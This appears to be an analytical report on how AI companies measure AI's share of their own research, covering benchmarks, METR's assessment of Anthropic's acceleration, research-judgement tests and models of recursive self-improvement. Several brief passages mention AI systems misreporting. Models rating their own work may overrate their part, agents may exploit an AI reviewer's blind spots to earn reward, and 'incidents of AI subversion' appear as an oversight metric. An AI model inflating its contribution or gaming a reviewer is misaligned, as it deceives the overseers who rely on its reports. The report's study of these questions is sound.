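The bias could also go the other way, because researchers who trust an agent more tend to give it harder work, which would lower its success rate and hide some of the improvement. Grouping tasks by length removes only part of the problem, because a three-hour monitoring job and a three-hour coding job fall in the same group. OpenAI could get a cleaner trend by holding the mix of tasks fixed, or by giving old and new models the same sample of real tasks.

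Ramez Naam, a writer sceptical of forecasts of imminent superintelligence, draws a much less dramatic conclusion from the same data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he estimates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes, even after raising the figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. His figure for Google, which published a similar chart with Gemini 4 Argon, is about nine minutes. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives task lengths 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

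Some of this 33-fold gap may come from how people measure human time. METR's contractors took up to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers of its code, so if the companies' estimates assume an experienced insider, the same task will look much shorter on their charts than on METR's. That could explain a good part of the gap but probably not all of it, and Naam is right that agents are less reliable at real research work than their benchmark scores suggest.

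### Who has the ideas?

In a survey of 101 OpenAI research staff, the median respondent said they would give up 30 per cent of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months. In a separate question, the median respondent would give up 40 per cent of the team's headcount. These trades were hypothetical, but asking about them is more informative than asking people how much faster they feel.

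The same staff credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Researchers in post-training and safety said all the main ideas came from people. But some in pretraining had developed solutions with the agent, and one said it had suggested important ideas. Staff also thought they were still better than AI at choosing promising directions and judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing.

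The September usage data fit this account. OpenAI sorted the text from its agents into six phases of research defined by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Use grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. However, the data measure the volume of text, and a decision to abandon a project may take only one sentence.

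### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, is meant to measure how much of the company's AI R&D Claude does. Its best-known figure is the share of work at level AL4, where Claude "leads" and people supervise. That share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August.

Anthropic used its own models, including Claude, to rate how much of the work Claude had done. The models might overrate their own part, or count a project as theirs when a person had made the one decision that mattered. An outside check would be fairly simple in principle, since human raters could assess a sample of the same projects to see how often they agree with the models. The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent is too large for small rating errors to explain, but the exact figure depends heavily on how the raters distinguish leading from assisting.

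That month, Anthropic also reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. The two findings are compatible. Suppose Claude instantly did 26 per cent of the labour that the research originally required. By Amdahl's law, the research would go only 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The true effect could be larger because Claude also speeds up work that people lead, but the index does not measure that speed-up.

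### Has Anthropic's progress doubled in speed?

In November, a team from METR reached a higher estimate than Anthropic had. The team spent 11 weeks working with Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the main conclusion was that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

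Much of the public evidence again comes from benchmarks. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, this number has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR cautions that the index covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement.

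The result also depends on three models that Anthropic has not released. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with only the public models, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and its pace did not otherwise change. Outsiders can't test the unreleased models, so they can't check for themselves which account is right.

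The cause of the acceleration is harder still to establish. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, and attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. A burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but 80,000 Hours reports that these could not explain why it lasted. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the faster pace. Naam also thinks that Anthropic gained partly by catching up with its rivals, which is easier than advancing while in the lead.

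Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The numbers are consistent with both views. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR also notes that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, whereas Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate. A company near the threshold therefore has considerable freedom in deciding whether it has met it.

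### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Task success, the amount of code and the number of experiments do not measure the speed of progress, although all four can rise together.

| Quantity | Example | Why it may not mean faster progress |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks alone | The tasks may be easier, or may not be what holds up the research |
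| Amount of code | Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's merged code | People still have to review it, and some may be unnecessary |
| Number of experiments | OpenAI's count per experimenter reached a record in August | More computing power allows more experiments, including poor ones |
| Speed of progress | Anthropic's index rises 1.9 times as fast | The cause may be something other than AI |

Research happens in steps, and a delay at one step holds up the rest. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint at Anthropic once Claude was producing so much code. OpenAI expects that the tasks in its own research that are hardest to automate will take up more of people's time and become the bottlenecks.

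OpenAI's figures show that agent work can grow much faster than the rate of model improvement. Agent work at the company grew elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour agent-workdays per researcher per day. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, the best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17 per cent faster than Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The two estimates cover different periods, and much of the agents' recent work will only show up in later models, but the figures show nothing close to an elevenfold acceleration. Agent-workdays measure how long the agents ran, including time they wasted.

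Self-reported productivity is an even poorer guide. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's strongest internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and an individual's gain does not carry over to the whole company. If it did, Anthropic's progress would be far more than twice as fast.

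### What else could companies report?

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for AI R&D automation in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, and recommend using them in combination because each has its own blind spots. Some would show how much of the work AI does:

- results on AI R&D benchmarks, and randomised trials that compare people and AI;
- staff surveys and records of how researchers spend their time;
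- the number of researchers, how the company divides its computing power, and how much of its R&D budget goes to capital.

Other measures concern oversight, meaning whether people still understand and control the research. They include how often the company uses AI for high-stakes decisions, what AI systems have permission to do, how many incidents of AI subversion occur, and how well past reviews caught errors. A rise in AI's use for important decisions would be far more worrying if defects in AI-generated work were rising too.

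The companies have published much more about the first group than the second. OpenAI's reports include spending, a survey and the time staff spend on safety, which grew by 77 per cent between January and September. They include less about how many of the agents' mistakes get past reviewers. The success rates also leave out missed mistakes, because a classifier that overlooks one would count the task as a success. TechRadar reports that tasks that appear finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct.

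Chan and colleagues also want companies to measure safety research separately from capabilities research. An agent that doubles the speed of both has a very different effect from one that speeds up only capabilities research, where success is easier to measure.

### Real work, but little outside checking

Company data have a major advantage over every benchmark in this field because the tasks are real. Nobody had to simplify them for automatic scoring, and there are far more of them than the seven problems in RE-Bench or the two papers in the shadow evaluation. With this much data, OpenAI can show that agents are good at watching training runs and poor at inference code, a difference that an average over a few tasks would hide.

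Outsiders mostly can't check these numbers. They also can't use them to rank the companies, because OpenAI counts completed tasks, Anthropic rates who led the work, and each defines its own categories. Both companies have reasons to look capable to investors and careful to regulators, and it isn't obvious whether these pressures raise or lower a given figure.

METR's assessment is an improvement on self-reporting, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, but the company under assessment still chose what the public could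 see.

According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR does not accept payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access to their models and free usage. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Outside evaluators' access still depends on company policy.

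Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. Officials could then require the same definitions from every company and inspect the evidence behind each company's report without sharing it with competitors.

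## Why is open-ended research hard to benchmark?

Independent tests of open-ended research would be valuable because outsiders can't check most of what AI companies report about their own research, but only a handful exist. The usual explanation is that there is no answer key, judging the work takes an expert, a question stops being new once its answer is public, every project is expensive, and fixing the question or metric removes some of the choices the test was meant to cover.

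### No answer key

Even the original human-written paper on personas can't serve as an answer key, because an agent could answer the question well with a different method.

Open-ended research has no answer key, so it can't be scored by a simple automatic method, but it can still be benchmarked. Universities grade dissertations without an answer key, and Lee and colleagues had scientists write down their requirements in advance. The main difficulty is that somebody has to judge the work.

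### Judging takes expertise

Judging open-ended research arguably requires almost as much knowledge as doing it, but it can take much less time. The researchers who graded the agents' papers needed days for their reviews, whereas their own research had taken months.

Finding faults also didn't always require an expert. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agent's own AI reviewer had raised several of Africa's objections to the personas paper. The experts added judgment about which faults were fatal and whether the remaining results were worth publishing.

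### Questions go out of date

A benchmark is most useful when evaluators can give the same tasks to each new model. But the human-written paper on personas became public after the agent's run, so its research question would no longer be a fair test of a later model.

Kirgis and colleagues reply that new unpublished papers can replace the old ones. The supply is large, since leading conferences receive thousands of submissions a year. Comparing results over time is harder. If a model succeeds on two of ten questions this year and its successor succeeds on four of ten different questions next year, the new questions may have been easier. Evaluators could also run the old model on the new questions, but this doubles the cost and works only while the old model is available.

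### How many projects would be enough?

Suppose that an agent has a chance p of writing an acceptable paper and that its projects are independent. The chance that all n projects fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For two failures, the bound is about 78 per cent, so the two rejections in the shadow evaluation are compatible with any success rate from zero to roughly three in four.

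| Projects, all failures | Upper bound on success rate | Model usage at $3,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | $6,000 |
| 5 | 45% | $15,000 |
| 10 | 26% | $30,000 |
| 29 | 9.8% | $87,000 |
| 59 | 5.0% | $177,000 |

Bringing the bound below 10 per cent takes 29 failures. The $87,000 is the full allowance, and the two main runs each used less than half of theirs, but the figure excludes GPUs and expert time. If each review took two days, 29 reviews would take 58 working days. Each project also needs a different question, because repeated runs on one question mostly show how hard that question is.

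Measuring progress takes even more projects. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10 to 30 per cent, evaluators would need about 60 projects per model by the standard formula. The model usage would cost about $180,000 for each model tested.

Lee and colleagues got a larger sample by using an AI judge. Under their strict marking, each agent failed on all 15 problems, which puts an upper bound of 18 per cent on its success rate. They can't treat the 135 papers as independent trials, because all nine agents worked on the same problems.

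Even a low success rate could be useful. An agent that succeeded one time in ten would produce an acceptable paper for every $30,000 of model usage, which an AI company might consider cheap. But someone would have to find the one acceptable paper among the ten.

### What a fixed metric takes away

Evaluators can avoid most of these difficulties by choosing a problem with a metric. Anthropic did this in its April experiment on weak-to-strong training. It took the gap in performance between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers, and measured how much of that gap the agents closed. Two researchers closed about 23 per cent of it in a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power.

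Anthropic describes the project as open-ended. The agents proposed their own hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and decided how to score it. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Without a score, the agents would have had to work out what a useful solution was, and might have tested for transfer much earlier.

Even with a fixed metric, agents have to make some research choices. On the NanoGPT speedrun, for instance, they had to decide which methods to try and when to drop them. The metric made those decisions easier because a run that failed to improve the score was a clear sign that something was wrong. In the shadow evaluation, the agent had to decide whether a test had failed because the idea was bad or because the test itself was flawed.

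### Could AI reviewers do the grading?

Reliable AI reviewers would solve much of the cost problem. In the shadow evaluation, the agents' own reviewers never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. Both papers were bad, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that they can't tell whether the reviewers recognised this or would have rejected any paper.

The reviewers also need to be tested on good papers, and the human papers on the same two questions would be a natural choice. If an AI reviewer rejected those as well, its rejection of the agents' papers would be very weak evidence that they were bad.

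Good papers may also be rare, which makes the reviewer's job harder. If an agent wrote 100 papers and ten were good, a reviewer would accept about eight of the good papers and 47 of the bad ones, based on the acceptance rates that Lu and colleagues measured on 2025 papers. Experts would then have about half as many papers to read, but most would still be bad.

Kirgis and colleagues note that a reliable reviewer could also speed up progress, because companies could use its verdicts to train agents through reinforcement learning. The reviewer would need to be more robust for this than for ordinary grading. If it missed a certain kind of flaw, training would reward agents for producing it, so experts would have to keep checking the reviewer's judgments.

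### Tests of research judgement

Evaluators can collect far more data by testing individual decisions instead of whole projects. According to Chan and colleagues in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, an early experiment by Wen and colleagues found that AI systems could predict which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes outperforming human experts.

*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) adds this kind of prediction to a research agent. An agent can write 15 versions of a program in the time it takes to train a model with one of them. A research preference model is a language model that compares pairs of untried versions in a knockout tournament to pick the one to run.

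To measure its accuracy, the researchers took 1,000 pairs of programs from old agent runs. The correct choice in each pair was the program that led to the higher test score, either directly or through later versions built on it. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| One language model, by reasoning alone | 65–67% |
| A model that reads the reasoning of three others | 69% |
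| Pilot experiments, 5 minutes | 79% |
| Pilot experiments, 30 minutes | 83% |
| Pilot experiments, 4 hours | 84% |

A five-minute experiment helped more than combining the judgement of several models. In full runs on AIRS-Bench with a smaller model, the agent's average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711 with reasoning alone and to 0.729 with pilot experiments. Running every candidate and keeping the one with the best validation score would have given 0.748, so better choices at this step could have raised the score only a little further.

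Accuracy on these pairs probably overstates research judgement, because Foster and colleagues removed near-ties, which are the hardest cases. The old agents had also spent more time on programs that scored well early, so those programs had more chances to produce the best later version. The study also has no human baseline for the pairs.

More importantly, every task had a fixed metric, and the model only had to rank the candidates. Foster and colleagues found that language models were unreliable at predicting actual scores. A ranking always puts one candidate first, even when a good researcher would abandon them all. The agents in the shadow evaluation handled that decision badly.

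Anthropic tested models' decisions in real research without using a fixed metric. It selected 129 points in its researchers' early 2026 sessions with Claude where the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. Various models saw the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion in 51 per cent of comparisons and Claude Mythos Preview's in 64 per cent.

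Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had made a poor decision, so the 64 per cent does not show that the model has better judgement than the researchers. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If both rates apply to Mythos Preview, the judge would prefer its suggestions more than half the time in a mixed set only if the researcher had made a poor decision in at least 68 per cent of the cases. The 20 per cent may slightly understate the models' performance, since a suggestion as good as the researcher's might not count as better.

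The improvement between models is more informative than the comparison with people, although with a sample of 129, each figure is uncertain by about eight points either way. The judge is also a version of Claude and may favour suggestions that resemble its own. Human researchers could check a sample of its verdicts without grading a whole project.

### Dates, blind comparisons and later use

Evaluators who can't find unpublished papers could use questions whose answers appeared after a model's training ended. This gives them many more questions, and they can compare the agent's work with a finished paper. But the method works only if the agent can't find the paper online, and blocking the web also prevents a proper literature review. Garikaparthi and colleagues blocked selected web addresses instead, which works only if they thought of every place the answer might appear. The questions also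 stop working for newer models, whose training ends later and may include the answers.

Graders may also be biased against AI. To address this, people and agents could work on the same question with the same budget, and experts could grade the results without knowing who produced them. Chan and colleagues warn that such blind comparisons take much more effort than ordinary evaluations.

Graders may be able to tell which paper the agent wrote. The agent's personas paper had no figures in its main text and 16 references, while the human paper had 15 figures and 52 references. Putting both papers into the same format would hide a real weakness, because clear presentation is part of good research. The comparison also has to cover finished work, because ideas that reviewers like can disappoint when carried out.

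The most convincing evidence that a result is valuable might be that other researchers later use it. For example, developers used Muon to train much larger models. Evaluators don't have to predict whether such a method will be valuable, because its users find out. But adoption can take years, and by then the model that produced the result is obsolete. Researchers may also ignore a good result from an unknown source or adopt a mediocre one from a famous company. Later use could help evaluators check whether their faster tests predict which results prove valuable, but it is too slow to guide decisions about releasing a model.

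### Does AI progress depend on open-ended research?

Benchmarking open-ended research may be unnecessary if AI companies can make rapid progress without such research. Anthropic argues that major new ideas, such as the Transformer (the design behind today's language models), arrive years apart. In between, researchers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and agents are good at this kind of work. Even if Claude never learned to choose good research directions, people could choose them while agents did the rest.

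AI as Normal Technology, which has long doubted forecasts of runaway self-improvement, takes the opposite view in its essay. It expects agents to speed up narrow work, such as making models more efficient, but does not expect this to lead to broad self-improvement or explosive progress.

The NanoGPT speedrun provides evidence for both sides. By METR's classification, ideas invented in the contest account for only about a seventh of the progress, measured on a logarithmic scale. But contestants still had to decide which existing ideas to try. The Decoder reports that two of the most active contributors told METR they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

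Failures like these are tolerable on the speedrun but not when each trial means training a large model. The dispute therefore depends largely on how much AI progress comes from ideas that companies can test without much compute.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, examine this question with a series of economic models. They ask when AI progress would become a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that it would keep speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. One of their models separates narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful in the wider economy. In simplified notation, algorithms improve at an accelerating rate if

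s + a × b > 1

Each letter is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. Here s is the effect of better algorithms on the rate at which researchers find further improvements, b is their effect on narrow capabilities, and a is the effect of narrow capabilities on the rate of improvement.

The condition does not require broad capabilities, so agents could speed up algorithmic progress while remaining poor at much of the other work people do. This supports the view that verifiable tasks may be enough, at least for a while.

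Cunningham and colleagues also model why the acceleration might stop. Suppose that training an AI model requires two processes and that agents can improve only one of them. The other then limits the overall gain, as in Amdahl's law. They call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect agents to help most where results are easy to check, as in making finished models run faster, and less with designing new architectures. If new architectures turn out to be the bottleneck, an agent's ability to choose and abandon research directions will matter a great deal.

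*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. Many observers think agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. But Cunningham and Shetty suggest that an agent trying to raise a benchmark score might discover a way for models to learn from much less data, which would help with many other tasks.

They also use the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate how close AI companies are to self-sustaining acceleration. They estimate that gaining one point on the index requires algorithms that are about 15 per cent more efficient, and that 15 per cent more research effort eventually produces that improvement in efficiency. The acceleration therefore sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive.

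Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread this gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives a factor of 4^(1/16), or a gain of about 9 per cent, per point. They consider the fourfold figure too high, which would put the true value further below the threshold, but they also think the gain per point has been rising. The estimate is very rough, and because it treats capability as a single number, it can't show whether a lack of research judgement is holding progress back.

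In a 2026 note for METR, two researchers who co-wrote the paper say that the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

For now, the case that verifiable tasks can start an acceleration is stronger than the case that they can sustain one. One reason for doubt is that Anthropic says its staff now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue. When ideas are plentiful and large experiments are expensive, progress is more likely to be limited by the choice of what to run. Companies could test this by recording where the gains in each new model came from, how many approaches failed, and whether a person or an agent decided to abandon them.
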